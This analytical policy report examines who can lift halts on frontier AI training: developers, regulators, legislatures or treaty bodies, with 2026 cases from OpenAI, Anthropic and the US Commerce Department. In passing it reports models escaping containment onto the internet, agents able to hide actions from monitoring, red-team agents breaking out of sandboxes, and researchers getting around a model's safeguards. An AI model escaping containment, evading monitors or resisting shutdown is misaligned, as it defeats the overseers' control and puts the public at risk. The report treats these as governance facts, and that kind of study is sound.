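# Who Holds Authority to Lift a Halt on Frontier AI Development

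## What it means to lift a halt, and how to compare those who might do it

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time and the training runs meant to surpass them. A training run produces a model by using thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months to adjust its weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it behaves. Developers usually start with pre-training, in which the model learns to predict huge quantities of text and other data. Then comes reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and a scoring system rewards good attempts. Developers save copies along the way, so they can stop a run and later resume it from the last copy.

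A halt is a stop to some or all of this work. Resumption is the restart after someone lifts the halt or it expires, and the decider is the person or body whose decision ends it. Some laws identify frontier models by compute, the amount of calculation used in training. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, uses legal compute thresholds in one safety document, its *Frontier Governance Framework*, but not in another, its Preparedness Framework. Whether a halt covers a particular training run can therefore depend on which definition it uses.

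A halt can be lifted gradually. When OpenAI restarted research after a security incident in the summer of 2026, it went through its workloads one at a time, as *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, considers a treaty that caps training compute and then raises the cap in steps until it is so high that the treaty has in effect ended. A halt can also end while the danger remains. Finke distinguishes the case where the agreement has achieved its purpose from the case where a party wants to leave even though it has not. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, proposes a halt that could end in the second way. The United States would pause first and try to negotiate a slowdown with China. It would resume only if the talks failed, and then as slowly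 as circumstances allowed.

Until 2026 most of this was hypothetical. That June the US Commerce Department cut off foreign access to two Anthropic models, then withdrew its order. OpenAI paused some training in August, and by early September Anthropic had disclosed a pause of its own (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*). Later that month Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the whole industry to slow down. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI backed the call, and a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman dismissed it as "fearmongering" (White, *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development*). On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had put off pre-training its next model until at least January to address safety and security concerns (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*). People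 were now stopping frontier work and restarting it, with little written guidance on who should decide to restart it. Finke observes that the mechanism for weakening or ending an agreement "has received little attention" because early proposals concentrated on the restrictions. Finke surveyed arms-control and environmental agreements from the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 to the Paris Agreement and found none with specific criteria for ending the whole treaty.

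### Where a halt comes from

The simplest source of a halt is a company's own decision. A developer may stop immediately, or it may promise in advance to stop under certain conditions. Meta, for example, has promised to stop development if a model reaches its critical risk threshold and the company cannot mitigate the risk. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes and grades this commitment. A company can freely lift such a halt unless it has bound itself to someone else.

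In a government order, an official uses existing legal powers to stop a named company or activity. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes the leading example. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreign person access to its Mythos and Fable models. The department ended the directive on 30 June, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls suspending Anthropic's Claude Fable 5* (2026). The order restricted the use of finished models but not training, so it was only marginally a halt to frontier development. It still follows the usual pattern, in which the office that issues an order can also withdraw it.

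A legislature can also impose a halt by statute, either directly or by setting the conditions that trigger one, so no official has to choose when it begins. Such a law could be quite narrow. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) outlines US legislation that would include speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better versions of themselves without human guidance. In the same essay, Amodei calls a general pause "both infeasible and undesirable".

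Last, in a multilateral halt, several countries agree by treaty to keep a halt together. In Finke's working example, the members are the NATO states and China. People disagree about whether such a treaty is possible. *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn't*, an article from the Australian Institute of International Affairs, argues that neither Washington nor Beijing would accept a freeze unless it could confirm that the other was complying. If that is right, distrust matters as much for ending a treaty as for starting one, because a government that distrusts its partners will want to be able to leave without their consent.

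These sources mix in practice. *Coordinated Pausing*, an early proposal for developers to stop work when a model fails tests for dangerous capabilities, has four versions. Developers pause voluntarily under public pressure, agree among themselves to pause, submit their models to a single auditor, or pause because the law requires it. In each version they resume only after reaching certain safety thresholds, so somebody has to determine that they have reached them. The source of a halt suggests who that might be but doesn't settle it, because a legislature can hand the decision to an agency, and a company can promise to wait for an outsider's approval.

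### Deciding, vetoing, advising and being able to restart

Suppose a company, Corvid, is halfway through a training run when its engineers discover that the model has reached a computer outside the closed network meant to contain it. The law of Corvid's country stops any run after such an event. The same law lets the national regulator permit a restart, but only after a panel of nine scientists has read Corvid's evidence and given the regulator an opinion.

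The regulator has the power to decide, since its signature ends the halt. The panel can only advise, so the regulator can refuse to sign even if all nine scientists call the run safe, and can sign even if all nine object. Corvid has neither power, but it has the practical ability to restart the run because it owns the chips, holds the saved copy of the model and employs the people who know how to continue. It could do so illegally while the halt is in force. It could also obtain permission and never use it, because lifting a halt allows the work but doesn't require it.

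A one-sentence change to the law, allowing the regulator to sign only if at least five of the scientists agree, would give the panel a veto. The panel could then keep the run stopped for as long as it liked, but it could not start the run, because the regulator could still say no.

These roles are harder to tell apart in practice. In July 2026 the Trump administration lifted limits on the release of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 after the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a testing body inside the Commerce Department, had examined the model, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). The administration made the decision, but someone following the news could easily have thought the Center did. The body with formal authority may also not be the one that really decides. If nobody on a regulator's staff can follow the technical evidence, the regulator will probably sign whatever its advisers recommend, so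 the advisers in effect make the decision.

Practical ability deserves more attention than it usually gets. The June order concerned only foreign users, but Mayer Brown notes that Anthropic said it could not block them separately at short notice, so it shut the models off for everyone. Engineers may be able to transfer some of this ability from developers to governments. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, by Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, outlines measures that would let governments carry out a coordinated halt. Finke cites proposals in which treaty members hold keys to each other's AI infrastructure, so that any one of them can stop development by withholding its key. Members could then physically enforce a veto that would otherwise exist only on paper. Finke's own analysis assumes that no such system exists, and that the main consequence of breaking the treaty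 is therefore damage to a country's reputation. On that assumption, a country could restart early if it chose to.

### What happens if nobody acts

Every halt has a default, even if its drafters didn't consider one. The halt either lapses on a set date unless someone extends it, or continues until someone lifts it.

If a council of nine needs six votes to act, four members can block any decision, so the default determines which side can win with a minority. If the halt lapses by default, four members can let development resume by voting against an extension, even if the other five want one. If the halt continues by default, four members can keep development stopped, even if the other five want to resume.

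The default also determines who bears the burden of proof. If a halt expires unless renewed, those who want to keep it must show that the danger persists, but the developer holds much of the evidence and can simply wait for the halt to expire. If it continues until someone lifts it, the developer must show that resuming is safe. This gives the developer a reason to produce evidence, but also a reason to favor evidence that supports resuming.

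Some advocates of a pause want it to last a fixed time, and others want it to last until a condition is met. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute's open letter called for a pause of six months. *Mitigating pause failures*, by the campaign group PauseAI, rejects a fixed term and opposes any restart until there is "a good enough consensus" that developers know how to build AI that reliably does what people intend. It also addresses the opposite worry, which it attributes to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, that a pause might become a taboo and permanently deprive humanity of the benefits of AI. To prevent this, PauseAI proposes stating the conditions for resuming clearly and in advance.

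Finke finds faults with both fixed end dates and open-ended agreements. A fixed date is easy to verify but tracks the risk poorly. Developers who expect the halt to lapse can spend the time preparing to scale up, and everyone who wants to influence the governments' decision on renewal knows when it will be made. An open-ended agreement follows the risk somewhat better, provided that the parties agree to end it only when the risk has fallen, but it may stay in force after it is no longer needed. If a treaty doesn't specify how it ends, the default under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties is that all the parties together can end it at any time, while one party alone generally cannot leave unless the treaty's nature or the parties' intentions imply a right to do so.

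Anthropic has used both forms. Its new 14-day wait between training a model that advances the frontier and using that model for research on more capable successors expires automatically. Its delay of pre-training "until at least January" sets an earliest restart date but no latest one, so the halt continues until the company acts.

### How to compare the bodies that might decide

The power to lift a halt could go to the developer itself, a national regulator, a legislature, a panel of scientists or an international agency. Finke grades the conditions for ending a halt by criteria such as how accurately they track the risk and how easily the parties can verify them. Comparing deciders requires different criteria, and this report relies mainly on four: technical competence, legitimacy, exposure to capture, and the ability to reach a decision when members disagree.

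Technical competence is the ability to judge independently whether the evidence supports a restart. It can be assessed by how many of a body's staff have trained or tested frontier models, whether the body can run its own experiments on the model in question, and whether it has the time and computers to do so. In the GPT-5.6 case, OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington and kept them there to answer questions, according to a single unnamed source in the Axios report. This may mean that the testing was thorough, or equally that the testers could not manage without the company's help. Developers will nearly always score best on competence, but their knowledge has limits. OpenAI paused work in September 2026 after a model got onto the public internet. According to *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (IANS, 2026), the company admitted that its safety case, the structured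 argument that the work was acceptably safe, had assumed the model could not do this.

A body has legitimacy when those affected accept its decisions as rightfully made, even the ones they disagree with. Its legitimacy can be judged by who appoints and can remove its members, which of the people who bear the risk have a voice in it, whether it publishes its reasons, and whether the losing side has complied in the past. White reports that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, responding to Amodei's call in September, said that AI "cannot be controlled by a handful of entities but must have broad representation". It is hard to say how broad that representation should be. Finke takes the gravest risks to fall on all of humanity, including people in countries that develop no AI, and by that standard even a council of every treaty member could leave out many of the people at risk. Legitimacy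 also doesn't depend on skill, since a voter may have no idea whether a larger training run is safe and still have a fair claim to a say in whether it goes ahead.

Regulatory capture occurs when a public body comes to favor the interests of the industry it oversees over the public's. Signs of exposure include who funds the body, where its officials worked before and hope to work next, and how much of its evidence comes from the companies that want to resume. The term hardly applies to a developer deciding about its own halt, because the developer is part of the industry. Lotz notes that both OpenAI and Anthropic have acknowledged that slowing down hurts them competitively. There can also be pressure to prolong a halt. Finke warns that somebody may spend money to keep an agreement in force after safe development has become possible. A company that lags behind its rivals would have an obvious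 motive to do so. The June order reportedly came after another US company raised concerns with senior officials about a way around the safety guardrails on Anthropic's models. Those concerns may well have been sound, but anyone assessing a decider should ask who gains from a longer halt as well as who gains from a shorter one.

The last point of comparison is whether a body can reach a decision when its members disagree. This depends on the number of members, the votes they need, any deadline, and who breaks a tie, and what the body did the last time it split is also evidence. A single official can always decide. A treaty council that needs unanimity may never do so, so Finke suggests, as a fallback, letting a chosen subset of the members move the agreement to its next phase. More research will not remove every disagreement, because some disagreements are about values. Two governments could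 read the same test results and vote differently because one cares most about mass unemployment and the other about AI systems that escape human control. Speed alone does not show that a body works well, since one that approves every request would also be fast. The number of votes required also affects whether a body tends to lift a halt too early or too late.

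## Finding out who can lift a halt under present law

The first place to check who can lift a halt is the document that created it, which may be an order, a statute, a treaty or a company policy. It should state who acted, under what power, and what has to stop. Sometimes it also states how the halt ends. When it doesn't, whoever imposed the halt can usually lift it. A minister can revoke a ministerial order, and a legislature can repeal its own statute. This rule is a sensible first guess, but relying on it alone would have led to the wrong answer in the United States in 2026.

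One obstacle is that some of the relevant documents are secret. In early August the Trump administration reportedly finished a framework for reviewing frontier models before their release, but it declined to publish the text. In ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), a group of advocates asked the president to release it. A month later it was still secret, and Conner (2026) noted in *The Many Open Questions*, an article for the legal site Lawfare, that outsiders therefore did not know which models the framework covers, who has access to it, or whether it prevents developers from sharing models with other governments. Conner calls the arrangement a de facto licensing system. No statute requires developers to seek approval, but they have had reason to seek it since June, when the US government came closer than any government had before to halting frontier AI.

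### The export controls of June 2026

On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of the same model. It offered Fable 5, which had strong safeguards, to the general public, and Mythos 5, which had fewer, to a small number of partners for defensive cybersecurity. Three days later, at 5:21 p.m. Washington time, Anthropic received the letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick that imposed the licence requirement and threatened criminal and civil penalties. Anthropic had about 90 minutes to comply, according to *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), an analysis by Spencer Fane, a law firm that represented an Anthropic customer in a suit over the order.

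The letter was an "is informed" letter from the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce office that runs export controls. Such a letter privately notifies a particular company that it needs a licence for particular transactions. Just Security, a law and policy forum, notes that Commerce has used these letters fairly regularly to restrict exports of semiconductors and chipmaking equipment to China. In this letter, Lutnick cited two powers. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets Commerce place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. A regulation also lets the bureau require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach a foreign military-intelligence service.

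Both were legally doubtful. Mayer Brown points out that Commerce had never before treated an AI model itself as a controlled item. The bureau had also concluded in three opinions, still on its website, that remote use of cloud software is not an export. The regulation on military intelligence concerns specific countries, including China and Russia, but Lutnick applied it to all foreigners. A court might therefore have ended the order, because courts can set aside orders that exceed an agency's powers. The customer sued to have the order set aside, but dropped the suit after access returned.

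The order had no end date. The licence requirement would last until the bureau sent another letter revising or rescinding it, according to HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5*. Anthropic could have applied for licences to serve particular users, but these would have created exceptions without ending the order. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of the bureau, told a House committee that the State, Defense and Energy departments review licence applications, whereas an "is informed" letter doesn't need their formal sign-off, as S&P Global (2026) reported. The Commerce Department could thus impose and withdraw the control alone, while an ordinary application would have involved four departments. This gave Anthropic a strong reason to negotiate with the Secretary, which it did.

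It had to do so without knowing exactly what the problem was. *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg report carried by News Times, notes that the letter did not say why the restrictions were necessary. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic complained that officials had given it only verbal evidence. The trigger turned out to be a report by Amazon researchers, who had got around Fable's safeguards and used the model to find software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code demonstrating how to exploit one. Anthropic then found that every other model it tested, including its own much weaker Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. The company had an interest in that result, but more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts also urged Lutnick in an open letter to lift the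 restrictions. Kessler told the committee that the decision rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks. When members asked who had done the analysis, Kessler pointed to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the testing body that later examined GPT-5.6.

Lutnick lifted the order in two steps. On 26 June, a second letter let Anthropic supply Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations and let the company's foreign employees use it. Lutnick had determined that appropriate safeguards were in place, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Fable 5 stayed under the order until 30 June, when a third letter withdrew the controls on both models. Anthropic restored general access to Fable 5 the next day.

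The third letter lists three commitments by Anthropic: to detect and address security risks proactively, to work with the government on protocols and standards for current and future releases, and to inform it of malicious activity. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) adds that the company had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, which blocked the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases. The company also promised government testers early access to models that significantly advance capabilities relevant to national security, along with staff to work beside them and a share of its computing power. Most of this has little to do with a single flaw in one model's safeguards. An official with sole power to lift an order, and no published criteria for doing so, may be able to ask for almost anything. But Anthropic says the commitments partly reflect work it was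 already doing with the government, so it is hard to tell how much of this it agreed to in order to get its models back.

The administration gave little public explanation for the withdrawal. Lutnick attributed it to the bureau's evaluation of "the diversion risks now presented" by the two models, as quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Anthropic reported that the Center's researchers had tested the old and new safeguards and found both extraordinarily strong. If the old safeguards were already that strong, the new classifier can't fully explain why the administration changed its mind. In September Lutnick said more bluntly that the administration now trusted the company because "they've done what we asked," in an interview reported in Axios' *Lutnick* (2026).

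Commerce reserved the right to reconsider the withdrawal if circumstances changed or if Anthropic failed to keep its commitments. Spencer Fane notes that the letter sets no criteria for bringing the controls back and does not guarantee notice, a hearing or an appeal. The exact terms of the commitments are not public, so an outsider could not tell whether Anthropic had broken them.

### Where the working rule goes wrong

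The episode involved two stops. Lutnick imposed and later withdrew the government's order, which fits the rule, but that order covered only foreign nationals. Anthropic itself had switched the models off for everyone else, and only Anthropic could end that stop. The company was eager to resume, and Fable returned one day after the government's decision. A company with doubts of its own could have left the model off indefinitely.

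Because the order covered only finished models, Anthropic remained free to train their successors. The order came closest to restricting development in its effect on staff. Under export law, giving controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States counts as an export, so Anthropic's non-citizen employees also lost access, until the letter of 26 June exempted them for Mythos. Mayer Brown warns that, on a broad reading, the same logic could require a licence whenever foreign employees develop or maintain AI infrastructure. An order of that kind could slow a training run considerably, but it would restrict only who may do the work, so a developer with enough American engineers could continue.

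The rule is harder to apply to OpenAI's GPT-5.6. On 26 June, the day of Lutnick's second letter, OpenAI released the model only to a small group of partners, at the government's request but without an order. Legally, OpenAI had imposed the limit on itself and could have dropped it at any time, but it waited until the administration approved a broad launch in July. Conner, who works for the Center for American Progress, uses this sequence as one of the main examples in an earlier article for the think tank, *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, and argues that the treatment of Anthropic served as an implicit threat to everyone else. The Center is a firm critic of the administration, but Kessler told the House committee something similar, that companies now know the bureau has "tools at our disposal" to limit a model's spread if they don't follow the voluntary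 process.

When a halt looks voluntary, who can lift it depends less on who announced it than on what would happen to the company if it resumed without asking anyone. If the Commerce Department would probably send the company a letter, the government decides when the halt can end, whatever the paperwork suggests.

### What the executive order and the Accord allow

The voluntary process comes from an executive order of 2 June 2026, ten days before the export controls. It directs agencies to set up a framework under which developers can let the government access a model up to 30 days before release and work with officials to choose "trusted partners" for early use. Security officials had 60 days to develop a classified process to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". The order also creates a clearinghouse where companies and the government can share information about software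 vulnerabilities.

The order gives nobody the power to stop a model. Its text expressly rules out reading it as authority for mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits. The president could not have created such a system by order alone. Another article in Just Security argues that this would take either an existing statutory power, which the order doesn't invoke, or a new law from Congress. So the order does not legally require anyone's permission to release a model or restart work on one. The power behind the framework comes from export control law, which Congress wrote for other purposes.

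The White House Accord on Super Intelligence adds even less in law. President Trump and six AI companies signed it on 29 September 2026, committing the companies to internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026). These commitments are voluntary, as the CBS News headline *Trump and major AI executives sign "morally binding" voluntary controls* states. If an audit finds a problem and a company's board halts work, the same board can decide to resume it. The White House has considered turning the commitments into binding regulation, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. Such a regulation would change who can lift a halt only if it gave that decision to someone outside the company.

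### Europe, California and New York

The European Union has a more explicit power. Under Article 93 of its AI Act, the European Commission can request that the provider of a general-purpose model restrict its availability, withdraw it from the market or recall it. The Commission can fine a provider that ignores the request up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Its enforcement powers over such models began in August 2026. Before a restriction is necessary, a provider can offer commitments to reduce a systemic risk, and the Commission can make them binding and declare that there are no further grounds for action. This resembles what happened between Commerce and Anthropic, except that a statute provides for it.

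Article 93 has no clause on ending a restriction, so the working rule applies: the Commission could withdraw its own measure, and the EU's courts could annul it. The Act contains a clear exception to this rule for AI systems, the products that companies build on models, because another body's decision can force a national authority to lift its own order. The authority can order a dangerous system off its country's market, but it must withdraw the order if another member state objects and the Commission finds the order unjustified.

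Like the June order, these powers concern the market. Article 2 of the Act exempts research, testing and development before a model is on sale or in use. The Commission would struggle to find a basis in Article 93 for stopping a training run.

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, gives no one the power to order a halt. It requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework, follow it, and report serious incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. The law may affect a halt that a company has promised in its own framework, because the company can be fined for breaking that promise. The company can still end its own halt by rewriting the framework, provided that it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in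 December 2025, also relies on published safety plans, incident reports and penalties. It creates an oversight office in the Department of Financial Services but gives no official the power to stop or restart development.

### Who would end a stop under the pending US proposals

In July 2026 Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced a bill that would give a named official the power to shut models down. Lieu said the June episode proved the bill was needed, since Washington had to improvise with a trade instrument, and argued that "Emergencies are the wrong time to invent procedure." The bill sets out in some detail how to shut models down but has no procedure for restarting them.

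The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order proportionate action, up to shutting a model down, after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence and determining that a "covered incident" has occurred. Covered incidents include a model resisting a lawful shutdown, hiding its capabilities from a monitor, or causing at least ten deaths or $100 million in damage through behavior its developer did not intend. The company must preserve the model's weights, which makes it possible to restart the model later. The Secretary must verify that the company has obeyed, and disobeying could cost it $20 million a day.

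Such an order doesn't expire, and no clause specifies who ends it, on what evidence or by when. Presumably the Secretary could withdraw it, but the bill doesn't specify whether the Secretary would have to consult the other two officials again. Congress would receive a report on the decision to stop but not on the decision to restart. A company's best argument from the text is probably that an order is no longer proportionate once the danger has passed.

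The bill does provide an appeal. The company has 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, and the Secretary has five days to answer. Silence counts as a refusal, and the order stays in force throughout. The company also has 60 days from the order to go to the federal appeals court in Washington. This works reasonably well for a company that thinks the order was a mistake from the beginning, but badly for one that accepts the order, fixes the problem and wants to resume. If the same timetable had applied in June, Anthropic would have known the outcome of its request by 19 June, a week before Lutnick first eased the restrictions and eleven days before the company announced its new classifier. A developer that needed three months for its repairs would miss both deadlines and depend on the Secretary's goodwill.

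The bill also mainly concerns models already in operation. It lists actions such as stopping a model from answering requests, cutting off users and shutting the model down. The list is not exhaustive, so a Secretary might also try to stop a training run, but a company could fairly object that Congress had shown no such intention. The bill would not cover a developer with no commercial product, because it applies only to companies that offer such a system to others and earn at least $500 million a year from it. The Secretary could change that definition by rule.

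Conner wants Congress to give the executive a temporary power to restrict models, with mandatory disclosure, access to the courts and possibly a congressional override. A temporary power would at least settle the question the Kill Switch Act leaves open, because a restriction would lapse unless someone renewed it. An override would let Congress end a restriction the executive wanted to keep.

Under Anthropic's draft bill, which Politico published in October 2026, the government could block a model only by showing a court an imminent catastrophic risk, according to The Next Web's report that month on the company's plan to revise the draft. If the block were an injunction, the court that issued it could modify or dissolve it when circumstances changed, as is usual in American law. The developer would then have to persuade a judge that it was safe to go ahead, and a regulator that had changed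 its mind would also have to return to court.

Amodei's outline of November 2026 goes furthest toward regulating development itself. Its five principles are risk assessment, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits on AI systems improving AI systems, and pacing the frontier. It would give the government power to block risky training, and would have developers wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. The wait would end by itself, but someone would have to lift a block on training. Any bill based on the outline would have to settle whether the official who blocked a run can also release it, what the developer must show first, and what happens if the official never replies.

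## Letting developers decide when they are ready

Neither American nor European law clearly gives an outsider authority over restarting a training run, so for now the developer decides when it is ready to resume, without anyone else's approval. This is called self-certification, and OpenAI and Anthropic both relied on it in 2026.

### Who signs inside the company

Suppose engineers at OpenAI have repaired the fault that stopped a run and want to continue. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the Safety Advisory Group, made up of leaders from different parts of the company, would review their evidence and recommend safeguards. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, would approve or reject the recommendation. The board's Safety and Security Committee oversees these decisions. The board can reverse them or order a different course, but it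 has to notice a problem and choose to step in.

OpenAI wrote the framework mainly for releases, so applying it to a restart requires some interpretation. It covers training most directly when a model under development reaches the "Critical" capability threshold, the higher of two danger levels. OpenAI then requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risks during development, whether or not it plans to release the model. Leadership judges which safeguards are sufficient. Since November 2026, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, the company has also required a review before a model moves from research to use by its own staff, and another before release.

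Anthropic's equivalent is its Responsible Scaling Policy. Under the May 2025 version, the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether safeguards are adequate, and inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust before going ahead. The trust, whose members have no financial stake in Anthropic, can appoint a majority of the company's directors. It can't block a particular restart, but it could eventually replace a board that tolerated bad ones. Transformer's *Dario Amodei’s warnings don’t add up* argues that the company's reported plan to sell shares to the public would inevitably weaken its governance.

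Google DeepMind leaves the decision to internal councils. Under its Frontier Safety Framework of February 2025, bodies such as the AGI Safety Council approve a response plan once a model comes close to a dangerous capability. At all three companies, everyone who approves a restart works for the company or sits on its board.

The companies can also rewrite these rules. In 2023 Anthropic promised to stop training more powerful models if its safety measures fell behind. It dropped that promise in February 2026, arguing that if one careful company paused, less careful ones would set the pace. In April 2025 OpenAI announced that it might adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It added that it would still keep its own safeguards at "a level more protective" (*OpenAI says it may adjust its safety requirements*, 2025).

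In August 2026, with much of its work on a new model still on hold, OpenAI began rewriting its Preparedness Framework. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that most of the document dated from 2023 and that models were approaching or reaching its critical thresholds. An update was reasonable, and the changes OpenAI listed made its safeguards stricter. But a company that judges its own readiness while rewriting the standard could also lower the standard in order to meet it.

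Laws such as California's SB 53 only partly limit this freedom. When OpenAI (2026) published its Frontier Governance Framework in May, it explained that the framework shows how its practices fit California and EU law, while its Preparedness Framework includes practices that go beyond legal requirements. If a halt rests only on those extra practices, OpenAI can probably end it without answering to a regulator.

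### OpenAI's two pauses

On 18 August 2026 OpenAI disclosed that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It cited a July security incident involving its agents and preliminary evidence that Astra, a model then in development, might have reached the Critical threshold for cyberattack skills. The company used the time to harden its research systems and extend its monitoring. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run remained on hold while staff gathered evidence from smaller ones. Many other Astra workloads also stayed paused until engineers could move them to more secure systems, with priority given to safety research.

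OpenAI wrote "we" throughout its statement and didn't name any person, committee or outside body that had approved the restart. It didn't give start or end dates for the two weeks, or specify a test that the largest run would have to pass. The public could read what kinds of safeguards the company had added but couldn't check whether they worked.

The statement is more precise about stopping than about restarting. If monitoring software detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects them to pause the activity unless they can conclusively establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) describes this as a duty to pause immediately. OpenAI did not specify who may restart the activity, or what happens if the research team is satisfied but the security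 team isn't.

The second pause began on 20 September, after a research model got onto the internet. This time OpenAI announced in advance that training would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). Outsiders could not check whether this condition had been met, because it depended on OpenAI's own confidence.

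On 28 September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI said it was still building towards full safety cases. Training resumed on 1 October. OpenAI made this public on 23 October, so outsiders had no official word for 22 days that the pause was over.

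Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI had by then set teams of AI agents to break out of their restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws, which the company said it had fixed. The exercise also exposed a flaw in Brotli, a widely used data compression tool, and the Brotli project has since published a record of it. Outsiders can therefore confirm that the testing found a real flaw, but not that the containment now works.

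Reuters mentions no outside approval of the restart. The safety organisations METR and Redwood Research had examined OpenAI's internal system in a pilot review earlier in the year and published their findings the day before OpenAI's announcement. They found several vulnerabilities, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had patched every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

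### Anthropic's delay and its waiting period

Anthropic postponed its next pre-training run from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, although by its own account nothing had gone wrong. StanislavKrym (2026) reproduces Amodei's explanation in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, a post on the forum LessWrong. Anthropic had decided that its next generation of models required a higher standard of security and alignment (making AI systems behave as people intend) than it then had. It delayed the run mainly to protect the model's weights better and improve its alignment. In this passage Amodei doesn't define the higher standard, name who set it, or mention any outside approval. The announcement came on 30 November, when the delay had already begun.

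Amodei calls a six-week delay "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Lifland estimates that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because Anthropic's other research continues, though that estimate may be slightly low. Both could be right, since a delay can take away a good part of one company's lead while barely slowing the technology.

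Anthropic waits 14 days before it uses a new frontier model in its research. The wait ends automatically, so nobody has to certify that anything is safe. The company instead makes its judgement at the start, when it decides whether a new model advances the frontier. To check compliance, an outsider would need to know when training finished and when researchers first used the model. Evaluators with access like an employee's could find out both, and Amodei writes that Anthropic has begun working with some such evaluators.

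Lifland projects that if Anthropic kept to the wait throughout the period in which AI takes over AI research, it would delay the full automation of that research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, is much more critical of the wait, comparing the AI race to driving at 90 kilometres an hour through fog near the Grand Canyon and the new offer to slowing down to 85. Anthropic also describes the wait as an experiment, which it can presumably end whenever it likes.

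### Why leave the decision to developers?

The people who built a system usually know best what went wrong with it. After the July incident, OpenAI immediately stopped its frontier models from working in research clusters on runs that could execute code or use tools with internet access. It restored a more limited way to run code fairly quickly. A regulator would have had to learn how those systems worked before it could clear the workloads one by one, as OpenAI did. OpenAI also didn't need a new law, and Anthropic could adopt its waiting period in a single announcement while comparable American legislation was still an outline.

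Amodei also argues that voluntary restraint spreads. Anthropic asks recruits who chose it for a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down why, and those companies then tend to take more interest in the practice. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, accepts that this happens but doubts that it justifies Anthropic's strategy. A company that stays in front to set an example also pushes its rivals to go faster, and Mowshowitz considers even Anthropic's best practices woefully inadequate.

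Developers can know a system well and still be overconfident about it. The day after OpenAI announced its August pause, Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that Anthropic believed its own guardrails prevented the kind of misbehavior that might require a pause. By early September, Anthropic had disclosed a pause too.

The more basic objection is that the developer is judging its own case. While a halt lasts, the company pays idle researchers and watches its competitors catch up. If it restarts too early, much of the harm could fall on people who have no part in the decision. A company can take that harm seriously and still give too much weight to the losses it feels every day. OpenAI's option to adjust its requirements when a rival moves first makes this pressure explicit, because it allows a competitor's behavior to change what OpenAI counts as safe enough.

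When a developer decides to restart, employees who disagree can object internally or resign, and the board may listen. Outsiders who think the restart is premature generally have no right to see the evidence, demand reasons or ask another body to reconsider. By contrast, after the June export controls, an Anthropic customer could at least sue the government.

### Karpf's objection

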